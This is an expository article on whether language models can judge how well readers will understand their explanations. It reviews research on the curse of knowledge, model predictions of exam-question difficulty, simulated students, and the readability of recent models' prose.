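# Can language models judge whether people will understand their explanations?

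## What does it mean for a model to judge its own clarity?

People often ask language models such as ChatGPT and Claude to explain proofs, computer code, medical results and the models' own earlier answers, usually to someone who knows less about the subject. A model judges its own clarity when it estimates, before anyone has read an explanation, how well a particular reader will understand it. This self-assessment needs a stated reader, because a paragraph on eigenvalues that suits a physics student will confuse a ten-year-old. It also needs a stated test of understanding, which is harder to choose than it may seem.

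A model that judged its own clarity well could rewrite a bad explanation before anyone read it. Human experts face the same task whenever they teach or write, and psychologists have long documented the mistakes experts make.

### The curse of knowledge in people

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student in psychology at Stanford, asked people to choose a well-known song and tap its rhythm on a table while thinking of the tune. Other people tried to name the song from the taps alone. Beforehand, the tappers expected listeners to succeed about half the time. According to the commonly cited figure, which Rae-Dupree (2007) gave in the New York Times, listeners named 3 songs out of 120.

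Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, gave this kind of error its name (a colleague, Robin Hogarth, suggested it) and a measure. They had 51 business students read reports on eight companies and forecast each company's earnings for 1980. A second group read the same reports plus the true 1980 earnings, and earned money for guessing what the first group had forecast on average. For that task the true figure was useless, and the best policy was to ignore it. The informed subjects could not. Camerer and colleagues described their guesses with a simple model:

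informed person's guess = w × (true figure) + (1 − w) × (uninformed forecast)

An informed person with w = 0 sets the extra knowledge aside completely, while one with w = 1 assumes everyone else has it too. Suppose the uninformed group forecast $3.00 a share and the actual figure was $4.00. If an informed subject guessed that the group had forecast $3.40, w is 0.4.

People who had not seen the true earnings guessed the first group's forecasts without systematic error, so knowing the earnings seems to have caused the bias. Subjects still showed the bias when paid for accuracy, and telling them the right answer after each guess did not shrink it. Trading in an experimental market cut it by about half.

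One of the company reports suggests how the bias might arise. According to the report, an acquisition had lowered 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and the effect should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. To someone who knows about the rise, the remark about the acquisition looks like a hint that any careful reader would use, but other readers see it as one remark among many. A writer who knows where an explanation is going can similarly overestimate how clear a half-stated step is to readers. The linguist Steven Pinker counts the curse of knowledge among the main causes of bad writing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge*.

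Experts also misjudge whether they can explain a subject at all. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and then gave themselves lower ratings. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) found that expertise raised people's confidence in their ability to explain, but that when they wrote a full explanation, they were surprised by how little they could supply. The more educated participants judged themselves accurately on topics that were merely familiar, but not on subjects they had formally studied. Fisher and Keil think these participants hadn't noticed how much detail they had forgotten.

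Fisher and Keil's experts misjudged their own understanding, with no reader involved, whereas Newton's tappers misjudged what their listeners would recognize. A writer can make both mistakes in one paragraph by leaving out a step and then overestimating how easily the reader will fill it in.

### What carries over to a model

Researchers now apply this vocabulary to language models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) uses "curse of knowledge" for the finding that nearly all the models tested could solve many of the questions people find hardest, which makes them too capable to stand in for a struggling student. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) evaluated models using Nepal's school curriculum. Kimi K2 scored 0.95 for correct solutions but only 0.78 for explaining them clearly at the pupil's level. The paper compares such models to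 experts who have forgotten what it was like not to know their subject.

The curse of knowledge has a similar result in models and people, but a different cause. Versions of a model partway through training knew less than the finished model, but the finished model has no memory of being one of them, so it has no earlier ignorance to forget. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes two standard ways of testing for the curse, and this rules out one of them. In a memory design, people answer questions, learn the right answers later, and then try to recall what they first said. Their recollections shift towards the right answers. In a hypothetical design, people learn the answer first and estimate how they would have replied without it. Only the hypothetical design makes sense for a model, and even then the model can only infer how someone without the answer would think from what people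 have written.

That inference can go wrong in a recognisable direction. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models continued the spoken reasoning of real learners who were partway through a problem. The continuations were fluent, and they were more coherent, wordier and more focused on reaching the solution than what the learners said.

*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) suggests a better candidate for what people and models share. Its subjects studied trivia answers and estimated how many other people would know them. As they learned the answers, they relied less on their own experience, but their estimates still got worse because that experience was no longer informative. This differs from the usual account, in which knowledgeable people rely too heavily on their own experience. Someone who struggles with a question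 for ten seconds has evidence that others will struggle too. Once they learn the answer, they lose that evidence and have nothing equally useful to replace it. A capable model is plausibly always in this position. If it solves nearly every school problem immediately, its own success is almost no help in predicting which ones a pupil will be unable to solve.

Models may be better than human experts at describing what the experts do well, which experts often cannot put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o transcripts of mathematics tutoring and had it write down the steps that expert tutors follow when a pupil makes a mistake. People who had never tutored mathematics then wrote replies to pupils' mistakes. Those who had GPT-4o's steps came closer to expert quality than those who had steps drawn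 from interviews with experts. This result calls for some caution because GPT-4o also scored the replies, and the scores do not measure whether pupils would have learned more. GPT-4o also had records of real exchanges with pupils, whereas a model judging a new explanation usually has no such record of the reader.

### What training can teach a model about readers

Anything a model has learned about readers comes from training. In the first stage, it learns to predict text, including a great deal of text written by novices, such as confused questions, wrong answers, and requests to go over a step again. This gives the model extensive but secondhand exposure to what it is like not to understand something.

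Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, some procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the reward comes from.

Training with human feedback relies on people's preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices, so that it can reward many more answers than people could read. Raters presumably prefer text they can follow, so their choices carry some information about perceived clarity, which is how clear a reader says a text is. Their choices carry much less information about what they could do after reading, unless somebody tests that.

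Verifiable rewards replace the rater with a program, which checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests and rewards the model accordingly. The program does not directly reward the wording that leads up to the answer.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. A trace differs from an explanation of the same problem because it serves to reach the answer, while an explanation has to help a reader follow the reasoning.

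### Four measures of whether an explanation worked

The easiest way to measure clarity is to ask readers to rate it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) asked 12 people "Does this explanation make sense?" about each of two explanations, and 75 percent answered with an unqualified yes each time. Larger studies tend to use a five-point scale, whose wording often combines several qualities. The coherence item in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) covers both whether an explanation is sensible and clear and whether it captures the rationale, so it isn't obvious what score a reader should give an explanation that is clear but misses the rationale.

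A comprehension test measures what readers can do after reading an explanation. Good questions use a case the explanation did not mention, so readers cannot just repeat its words. A good design also includes people who never saw the explanation, since some readers would have passed without it.

Researchers use a different test to find out whether an explanation conveys how a model works. They ask readers to predict the model's answers to related questions, and the readers' success rate is the explanation's simulatability. A reader can do well on this test without learning anything true about the subject.

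The remaining measure is error-spotting, in which readers see correct and incorrect solutions and have to say which are which. A solution is legible if a reader can easily follow and check it.

An explanation can do well on some measures of clarity and badly on others. Suppose a shop takes 20 percent off a $100 coat and then another 10 percent off the reduced price, and a model explains that the discounts add up to 30 percent, so the coat costs $70. Someone rusty on percentages might well rate that explanation 5 out of 5 for clarity, then fail a comprehension test on successive discounts, because the right price is $72 (the second discount applies to $80 and removes $8). The same reader could still predict that the model would treat discounts of 30 and then 10 percent as 40 percent off, and would be correct if the model stuck to its rule. This reader accepts the mistake, but a bookkeeper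 would see it at once because the explanation states the faulty step so plainly.

Ratings track quality to some extent. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) asked 887 biology and biochemistry students to rate their satisfaction with an explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. A good explanation, that people project their own knowledge onto others, averaged 0.83. A circular one, that people make more mistakes when judging others' knowledge, averaged −0.04. Adding an irrelevant sentence about brain scans lowered the good explanation's average to 0.28 and barely changed the circular one's.

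In their online study, with 430 participants and 18 topics, good explanations again got higher ratings than circular ones, but by surprisingly little. The ratings were of satisfaction and quality, which are close to clarity but not the same. Irrelevant neuroscience raised them mostly among people with less expertise, who are the readers most explanations are for.

### Ranking and calibration

The simplest way to get a self-assessment from a model is to ask for a score. *FaithLens* (2025) contains a typical prompt, which asks for a readability score from 1 to 5 based on how easily a reader can follow the reasoning. A language model used this way is a model judge, and its score is a self-assessment when it wrote the text. A researcher can also ask the model to predict what percentage of quiz questions a 15-year-old will answer correctly after reading the text, or to write two drafts and choose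 the one it expects the reader to understand better.

Each format is graded differently. When the model chooses between two drafts, researchers count how often it picks the one readers do better with, and guessing would be right half the time. They can compare a 1-to-5 score directly with readers' ratings on the same scale. If they compare it with quiz results instead, they can only check whether higher scores go with better comprehension, because a 4 does not correspond to any particular percentage. A predicted quiz result is the most demanding format because it can be wrong in two separate ways.

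Take five explanations with these results:

| Explanation | Readers' quiz score | Model's prediction | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| B | 50% | 85% | 35 points |
| C | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| D | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| E | 80% | 100% | 20 points |

The model ranks the explanations in the right order. The correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a rising straight line, is 1 because every prediction equals 60 plus half the readers' score. However, readers score 60 on average and the model predicts 90, so it overestimates their scores by an average of 30 points. The overestimate is largest for the worst explanation.

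Such a model is useful for choosing a draft, because it will always pick E, but its predictions don't show whether a draft is good enough. If a teacher wants explanations on which pupils score at least 70 percent, the model will approve all five, although only D and E meet that standard. Testing the explanations on real readers would reveal the formula and make it possible to correct the predictions, but the same correction might not work for other readers or another subject. A model can also have the opposite problem: if it predicted 60 percent for all five explanations, its errors would average zero, but its predictions wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

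Tullis and Feder measured both properties in people. They call the ranking property resolution (the correlation between estimated and actual difficulty) and the other calibration (the average estimate minus the average actual value). In their first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions three times. Each time, they saw the right answer and then estimated what share of other students would know it without studying. By the third round, the students' own accuracy had risen from 43 to 88 percent. Their average overestimate of how many others would know the answer had grown from 9 to 12 percentage points, and the correlation had fallen from 0.55 to 0.49.

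The second experiment separated the two measures by showing students the right answers for only half the questions. Across the rounds, students increasingly overestimated how many people would get those questions right, while their overestimates for the other questions held steady. But they also ranked difficulty better when they had seen the answers, probably because an answer gives clues to difficulty, such as how familiar it sounds.

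## Do models know what people find difficult?

Exam questions are a good test of whether a model can predict what people find hard, because testing organisations know how many candidates answered each one correctly. They usually find out by adding new, unscored questions to real exams, which is slow and expensive. A model that could estimate difficulty from the text alone would save much of that work, so researchers have repeatedly tried to use models this way.

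Most of them report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model's ordering of the questions matches the order from the candidates' results and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It does not measure calibration.

### Four exams and 21 models

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (December 2025) asked 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, to estimate the difficulty of questions from four exams. The models saw each question with its answer options and the correct answer. All the human difficulty data came from testing real students, but the level of detail varied by exam. More than 300 medical students had answered each question from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The Cambridge questions, which test English reading, had difficulty values from 0 to 100, while questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, were only labeled easy, medium or hard.

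| Exam | Questions | Average correlation with human difficulty | Share of all questions that over 90% of models solve | Same share among the hardest third for people (savant rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medicine) | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge (English reading) | 793 | 0.30 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.41 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

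The averages include some weak models, but even the best, GPT-4.1, averaged only 0.44 across the four exams. More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 did best on the medical questions, at 0.36, but scored 0.25 on SAT mathematics, where the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.40. The stronger models' estimates also clustered towards the easy end of the scale.

The models agreed with each other more than with the students, and the stronger models agreed with each other most. A second model is a poor check on the first because both may make the same mistake. Combining the 14 best models raised the correlation on SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical exam, adding weaker models lowered the correlation immediately.

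The savant rate is the share of the questions hardest for people that more than 90 percent of the models solve. On the USMLE it was 70.4 percent. The models did almost as well on the third of questions hardest for people as on the rest, so difficulty for people hardly predicted difficulty for models. On SAT mathematics the savant rate was 32.2 percent, while the same share across all questions was 55 percent, so the questions hardest for people were also harder for the models.

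*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) gives an example, from a similar exam for physician assistants, that suggests why medicine is the extreme case. A woman with a long medical history asks for a copper contraceptive coil, and candidates must say which of her conditions rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, which affects how the body handles copper. The question takes little reasoning, but candidates have to remember a fact that courses rarely teach, and the other options look like more familiar warning signs. A model trained on a large medical literature may well recall that fact easily.

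### Acting as a weak student

Asking a model to think like a weaker student doesn't reliably help. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* had models answer the questions as a weak, average or strong student, and their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 93.9 percent of the medical questions right when playing a weak student, and 94.6 percent as itself. Taking on a role while estimating difficulty helped some models on some exams and hurt others, with no consistent pattern.

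Averaging a model's estimates over all the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The paper attributes the improvement to noise cancelling out, since no single role reliably made the estimates more like real students' results.

The study also tested whether the difficulty estimates tracked the models' own mistakes. It used AUROC, the chance that a model had rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Most models scored around 0.55, and the highest score on any exam was GPT-5's 0.73 on the Cambridge questions.

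The paper calls this "metacognitive blindness", which seems too strong. The models estimated difficulty for students with the correct answer in front of them, and nobody asked how likely they were to get the question right themselves. Earlier work that the paper cites found that models' estimates of their own chances can be fairly well calibrated, and that larger models do better. Still, the result suggests that a model's own trouble with a question has little influence on how hard it expects people to find it. Tullis and Feder's subjects lost that kind of evidence as they learned the answers, while models seem to make little use of it even when they have it.

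### Newer models rank better but still expect too much of people

By October 2026 the rankings had improved. Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on 201 questions from the same USMLE set. Claude Opus 5 reached a correlation of 0.443 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.394, compared with GPT-5's 0.36 on the full set. With only 201 questions, each figure could be off by about 0.1 either way, but both are far above the earlier models' average of 0.13. Opus 5 did slightly better on the physician assistant exam, at 0.488.

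Calibration was still poor. The models gave each question a difficulty percentile from 0 to 100, so their ratings should have averaged about 50. On the USMLE questions, Opus 5 averaged 25 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19, and Sol never rated a question above 68.

Xiong and colleagues then tried to correct this with real results. They showed Opus 5 hundreds of other questions with their measured difficulty and had it write guidelines for judging new ones. One set included a warning not to treat a question as easy just because the fact seems elementary to a language model. With guidelines for rating single questions, Opus 5's average difficulty rating on the USMLE rose to 39, and it put more questions in roughly the right difficulty band. Its ranking did not improve (0.436 against 0.443), and the other four commercial models ranked questions worse than before. The guidelines seem to have led the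 models to rate the exam as harder overall without helping them identify which questions people find difficult.

*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme version of the same bias when models labelled the difficulty of college admission questions on reading and writing. GPT-5.4 labelled 92 percent of the medium questions and 57 percent of the hard ones as easy, and labelled fewer than 5 percent of the hard ones as hard. The older GPT-4.1 labelled 43 percent of the hard ones correctly. GPT-5's labels matched the real ones less well at its default reasoning effort than at the minimum.

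GPT-5 ranked the questions by difficulty better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did (a rank correlation of 0.46 against 0.34), even though its difficulty labels agreed less with the real ones. Wang and colleagues' paper is not an independent replication of the December 2025 study, because the two share several authors and probably most of their SAT reading questions.

If models are better at ranking, asking them only for comparisons should help. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six open-weight models pick which of two questions candidates would find harder. Each question appeared in at least 40 pairs, and the models were given every pair in both orders. A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the wins and losses into a single ranking. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, this raised the correlation on USMLE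 questions from 0.35 using direct ratings to 0.42. It chose correctly in only about 64 percent of pairs, but in more than 80 percent of the pairs furthest apart in difficulty. Ten to 15 comparisons per question gave most models nearly all the benefit.

These models all judged questions that someone else had written. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (An and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing self-assessment, because the models judged their own questions. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote quiz questions for two data science courses and labelled each one easy, medium or hard. Over ten weeks, 54 students gave 7,888 answers to 311 of the questions. The labels had a correlation of 0.06 with the questions' actual difficulty for students. They followed the questions' form instead, with "hard" questions being longer and more likely to contain numbers.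 This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both models were small and cheap, and about 70 percent of the questions were so easy that nobody got them wrong, which left little difference in difficulty to predict.

### Simulated classrooms and real student data

The strongest evidence that models can represent struggling students comes from asking them for hundreds of answers instead of one estimate, as Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) did in *Take Out Your Calculators*. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a US national assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. When they asked ten open-weight models directly what percentage of pupils would get each question right, the correlations with the real percentages were close to zero.

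They then had the models simulate classes of up to 300 pupils, with 25 percent of pupils below the basic level, 35 percent basic, 25 percent proficient and 15 percent advanced. Each simulated pupil answered every question, and the share who answered a question correctly became its difficulty estimate. Combining the three best models gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. The researchers chose those three after seeing how well they did, which inflates the result slightly, but averaging all ten models still gave 0.72 to 0.74.

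This is hard to reconcile with the December 2025 finding that role-play made little difference. The prompts may explain part of the discrepancy. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* deliberately said little about what a weak student is like, because it was testing the models' own idea of one, while Acquaye and colleagues used the assessment's descriptions of what pupils at each level can do. The two studies also used different models and questions.

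Acquaye and colleagues think that models that struggle with mathematics are better at imitating pupils who also struggle with it. Gemma 2 27B solved 74 percent of the questions and reached 0.78 for grade 12, while Qwen2.5 32B solved 93 percent and reached only 0.51. But Llama 3.1 8B solved fewer questions than either Qwen model in the main comparison and made worse predictions than both, so the difference may have more to do with the model family than with mathematical ability.

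The simulated pupils also often made different mistakes from real pupils. Their most common wrong answer matched real pupils' most common one on only 31 to 47 percent of questions, compared with 20 to 25 percent expected by chance. This matters for explanations because a writer who knows that 40 percent of readers will misunderstand a passage can tell that it needs work, but has to know how they misunderstand it to fix it.

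Training on real student data helps, although the gains vary:

- Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't hold conversations, on about 1,000 questions labelled with their real difficulty. Its rank correlation on new questions was 0.63, well above GPT-5.4's 0.40 but only just above the 0.60 that GPT-4.1 reached at its best setting with no training on the task.
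- Xiong and colleagues combined open-weight models' comparisons and test answers with simple features such as question length, and fitted the combination to real results. It reached 0.447 on the USMLE and 0.494 on the physician assistant exam, about level with Opus 5's direct ratings. Most of the improvement over the simple features came from the comparisons, which involved no student data.
- Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models to choose each answer as often as real students at a given ability level do. The method matched or beat the usual alternatives, and seemed especially good at predicting how sharply a question separates stronger students from weaker ones.
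- *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared models trained on real tutoring conversations with models that only had instructions to act as students. The trained ones were much closer to real students in style and in how often they were right, while the others answered correctly too often. Even the trained models sounded too much alike, missing the differences between one student and another.

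A question's difficulty depends on who is answering it, so no amount of data can give it one true difficulty. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports on two programming exams that shared most of their questions, one for domestic students and one for international students. An AI model rated the two exams about equally hard, but the average pass rate was 69 percent in one group and 38 percent in the other. A model told only that its reader is "a student" cannot predict both pass rates.

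### Stating what someone knows and writing accordingly

Even a model that had an accurate picture of its reader might fail to use it. Zhang (2026) tested this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* by having models play characters like those in video games. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks, and the model should reply, as the character, that it doesn't know.

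Each of the 480 scenes has a twin in which only the secret differs, for example a glove in the sewer instead of a mirror in the warehouse. To allow for lucky guesses, Zhang took the percentage of replies that named something from their own scene's secret and subtracted the percentage that named something from the twin's. A model that ignored the secret would score about zero, and one that always gave it away would score 100.

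Across 11 open-weight models, the leak was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character did not know and 72.2 points for English speech the character could not hear. Failure to understand the scene explains little of the models' language leak. When Zhang asked the models separately what the character could understand, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87 percent of the foreign-language scenes. In scenes where the model answered correctly, the leak was still 68.4 points. In one scene, the character complained that it couldn't understand a word and then mentioned the parking lot.

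Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did far better. They leaked 9 points or less in every main condition and nearly always passed on what the character was allowed to know. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked 26 points when it had only the list of languages, but 3 points when it reasoned for longer. So models can avoid the problem, but for some this depended on formatting. Gemma 4 31B went from no leak to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene information, and a combination of format changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from zero to 21 points.

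Several changes to the input reduced the leak in open-weight models. Stating plainly that the character did not speak the language cut it by about 33 points. Asking the model to list what the character could perceive, and then to answer from the list, cut it by about 65 percent, although some models put the secret on the list. In a second set of scenes, which also covered unseen actions and private messages, removing everything the character could not perceive cut the leak from 61 points to zero. Extra reasoning made little difference for most of these models.

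The game character says things it shouldn't know. A model explaining something has a related problem, but its error would be to leave out things the reader doesn't know. For example, it could correctly state that a ten-year-old has never come across square roots and then write an explanation that depends on them. Zhang's most effective remedy won't work here, because the model needs to know the subject to explain it. Listing what the reader knows before writing might help, but Zhang tested this only on short game scenes.

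### From exam questions to explanations

A model that judges the clarity of a text well could still misjudge the difficulty of a question. "Which of these conditions rules out a copper coil?" is a clear question that many people can't answer. Instructions for making tea can be muddled even though the task is easy. A model might identify an undefined term or a missing step in those instructions but be unable to estimate how many medical students remember that Wilson disease rules out a copper coil.

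The USMLE results are especially weak evidence about clarity. The people who write its questions follow guidelines against long-winded wording, irrelevant detail and misleading information. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier study of 12,038 of these questions in which no single feature of the text had a correlation with difficulty above about 0.11. If careful editing has removed most of the unclear writing, the remaining difficulty comes mainly from other sources, such as obscure facts and tempting wrong answers. The reading exams are closer to the task of judging an explanation because candidates must understand a passage, but their scores still mix the difficulty of the passage with that of the question.

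A model that predicts difficulty well could still be bad at judging clarity. It might correctly predict that pupils will find fractions hard but miss a skipped step in its own explanation, because it can fill in the step itself.

Judging how clear an explanation is partly resembles judging how hard a question is, because both depend on what the reader already knows. An explanation needs to spell out a step if the reader couldn't supply it, and newer models tend to overestimate what people can do. If the same bias affects explanations, models will leave out too many steps and predict comprehension scores that are too high, but they will be more reliable when choosing the clearer of two drafts. This is a guess from exam data, since none of these studies had the same model judge both question difficulty and explanation clarity for the same readers.

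## Why is text written by recent models often hard to follow?

An explanation can contain every step its reader needs and still be hard to follow because its sentences are awkward. Readers have complained about this in the latest models often enough that the prose of Anthropic's Claude models has a nickname, "Claudish". In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) checked whether the complaint had a basis by counting six kinds of wording that psycholinguists have linked to slower or less certain reading. They also tested one possible reason why models use such wording so often.

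### Six kinds of difficult wording

**Rare word sequences.** People predict words as they read. In a study of eye-movement recordings, Timkey et al. (2026) note that readers recognise a word more easily when it is predictable. The phrase "reader-patience budget" is hard to predict because few people have seen its words together, though each word is ordinary. Clark and colleagues counted neighbouring word pairs that never occur in a large collection of reference text, and measured how hard each word was to predict from the two before it.

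**Long dependencies** A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. One model wrote "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." The reader has to keep "guitar" in mind for eight words before reaching its verb, "teaches". Longer sentences can contain longer dependencies, so the researchers corrected for sentence length.

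**Object relative clauses without "that"** can be hard to follow. In "the book the professor wrote", the book is the object of "wrote" but comes first, so the reader must wait for the verb to learn what happened to it. Adding "that" after "book" at least signals that a clause is starting. Some of these clauses are easy, though. Few people will stumble over "the job you hate", for example.

**Stacked nouns.** Claude Sonnet 5 told a user they had a "horror movie soundtrack generator" in their skull. With three or more nouns in a row, readers have to work out which ones belong together and can get it wrong. The headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" seems at first to describe a squad helping a dog bite someone.

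Recent models sometimes use nouns as verbs, as when Claude Fable 5 wrote "So yes - calendar it". Most readers will take "calendar" for a noun at first and then have to reconsider. The count of such verbs also includes established ones such as "mirrors" and "cushions", which probably slow few readers.

Some sentences pair an inanimate subject with a verb that normally describes what a living thing does, as in "this asymmetry bites". Readers use the difference between living and non-living things to work out who is doing what to whom, so a mismatch can make them reanalyse the sentence. They also have to guess what "bites" means, which here is roughly "causes a problem".

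Most of these constructions are shorter than the plain alternative. "Calendar it" takes two words where "put it in your calendar" takes five.

### What the models wrote

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were large and recent: four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were versions of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, at different stages of training.

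Twelve models each held ten casual conversations on topics such as learning the guitar at 40. The nine large ones also looked for bugs in five software projects and discussed their fixes with the project's owner. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the human in both settings. When it played the owner, it was told to act as a non-expert on the code and ask for explanations in plain terms. All 14 models also wrote essays on seven school assignments, 980 in total.

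For comparison, the researchers used film and television subtitles for the chats, posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12. None of these is a perfect match, because a discussion of backup software will contain more stacked nouns than a film script, whether a person or a model writes it.

To separate wording from subject matter, they had a translation model turn each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps roughly the same meaning but uses more common words. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model that wrote the text could have expressed the same content without it. Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording in any text, which would exaggerate the difference. But the Llama models' text changed much less than the large models' did, so this tendency alone is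 unlikely to explain the result.

| Feature | Large models compared with human writing | Large models compared with the round-trip version |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | All nine use more (essays only) | Nearly all use more, in all three settings |
| Inanimate subjects with animate verbs | All nine use more (essays only) | Most use more |
| Nouns used as verbs | No consistent excess reported (essays only) | Most use more |
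| Object relatives without "that" | Most use more in conversation | Most use more, and use fewer with "that" |
| Long dependencies | Most use more in conversation | More in chat and coding, but not in essays |
| Stacked nouns | Most use more in conversation | More in chat and coding; in essays, a clear change for only two models |

The human comparison is weaker than the table might suggest. For the first three features, the table gives a human figure only for essays, and schoolchildren wrote the human essays. An essay with an adult vocabulary might contain more unusual word pairs without being any harder for an adult to read. The paraphrase comparison is broader, but it shows only that a plainer wording existed, not that a person would have chosen it.

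Translation changed essays less than it changed chat and coding. Each essay answered a single request, and Clark and colleagues suspect that compressed wording builds up over a long exchange. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original", or something very close to it, four times.

The likely cause is something in the later stages of training, not model size. Olmo 3 7B comes in a base version that has only learned to predict text, an Instruct version trained further to follow instructions, and a Think version that reasons at length before answering. The excess of rare word sequences grew from the base model to Instruct to Think, which had as large an excess as the frontier models despite being far smaller. The two Llama models and the Olmo base and Instruct models were also closest to the pupils' essays in their word sequences and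 verbs. However, comparing three versions of one model isn't enough to tell which part of the later training matters.

The problem also doesn't grow with every release. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons across the three settings, and in eight of them the margins of error did not overlap. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a separate analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which compared articles by ten models and by people on 9,974 topics. Graphite's measure of how far a model's word use differs from people's fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5. But Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has moved further from human writing. Unusual word choice is not the same as difficulty, but both measures were lower for Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5.

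### Does it slow readers down?

Clark and colleagues inferred difficulty from earlier experiments instead of testing readers themselves. Most of those experiments used sentences that researchers had written to isolate one feature. A reader may easily understand "calendar it" in a friendly chat, or get used to it after a week. The study also covered only English and a small number of topics and software projects.

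*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (Cekini, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a reading test. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles in its own words, keeping the same facts. They then used a small model, which they had trained on records of people's eye movements, to predict how long people would take to read each version. They say they know of no earlier systematic comparison of reading times for human text and model rewrites.

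| | Human articles | GPT-5.6 Terra rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 511.2 words | 496.4 words |
| Predicted reading time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total reading time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

By these figures, the rewrites take slightly longer to read per word than the originals, but slightly less time overall because they have fewer words. The rewrites used longer and less common words, and the predicted time per word tended to rise more in articles that Terra had shortened more.

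The differences are tiny, however. On new texts by people, the predictor was off by an average of 15 or 16 milliseconds per word, more than four times the difference here. Averaging over 496 pairs removes much of the random error, but it would not remove a consistent one. Such an error could arise if people react differently to a model's style, because the predictor was trained only on data from people reading human prose.

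Cekini and colleagues found the words of the rewrites about 6.5 percent more predictable than those of the originals, which seems to contradict Clark and colleagues' finding that the word sequences of model text are less predictable. The studies used different tasks and different measures. Cekini and colleagues used a language model that takes in much more of the preceding text, whereas Clark and colleagues looked only at the previous two words. When an odd phrase appears for the fourth time in a text, it is still a rare sequence, but the earlier uses make it easier to predict. Which measure is closer to a reader's experience depends on how much of the earlier text the reader remembers.

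Older readability formulas give very different results. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression? (2026)* compared people's writing with text from six models, including the now old GPT-4o, and found the human text consistently more complex. On the Dale–Chall scale, which rises with longer sentences and less familiar words, people averaged 8.5 and several of the models scored 1.0 or less. One reason for the discrepancy is the age of the models, since Clark and colleagues also found the fewest problems in the older models they studied. Another is that the formula doesn't measure whether a metaphor makes sense. It would rate "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" as very easy because the sentence is short and uses everyday words.

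### Rewarding short answers

Clark and colleagues suggest that dense prose is a side effect of training for mathematics, code and reasoning with verifiable rewards, which don't depend on whether a person can follow the answer. A model also has limited space for its text, which may lead it to use fewer words. Training on human preferences is a less likely cause because it tends to reward longer answers.

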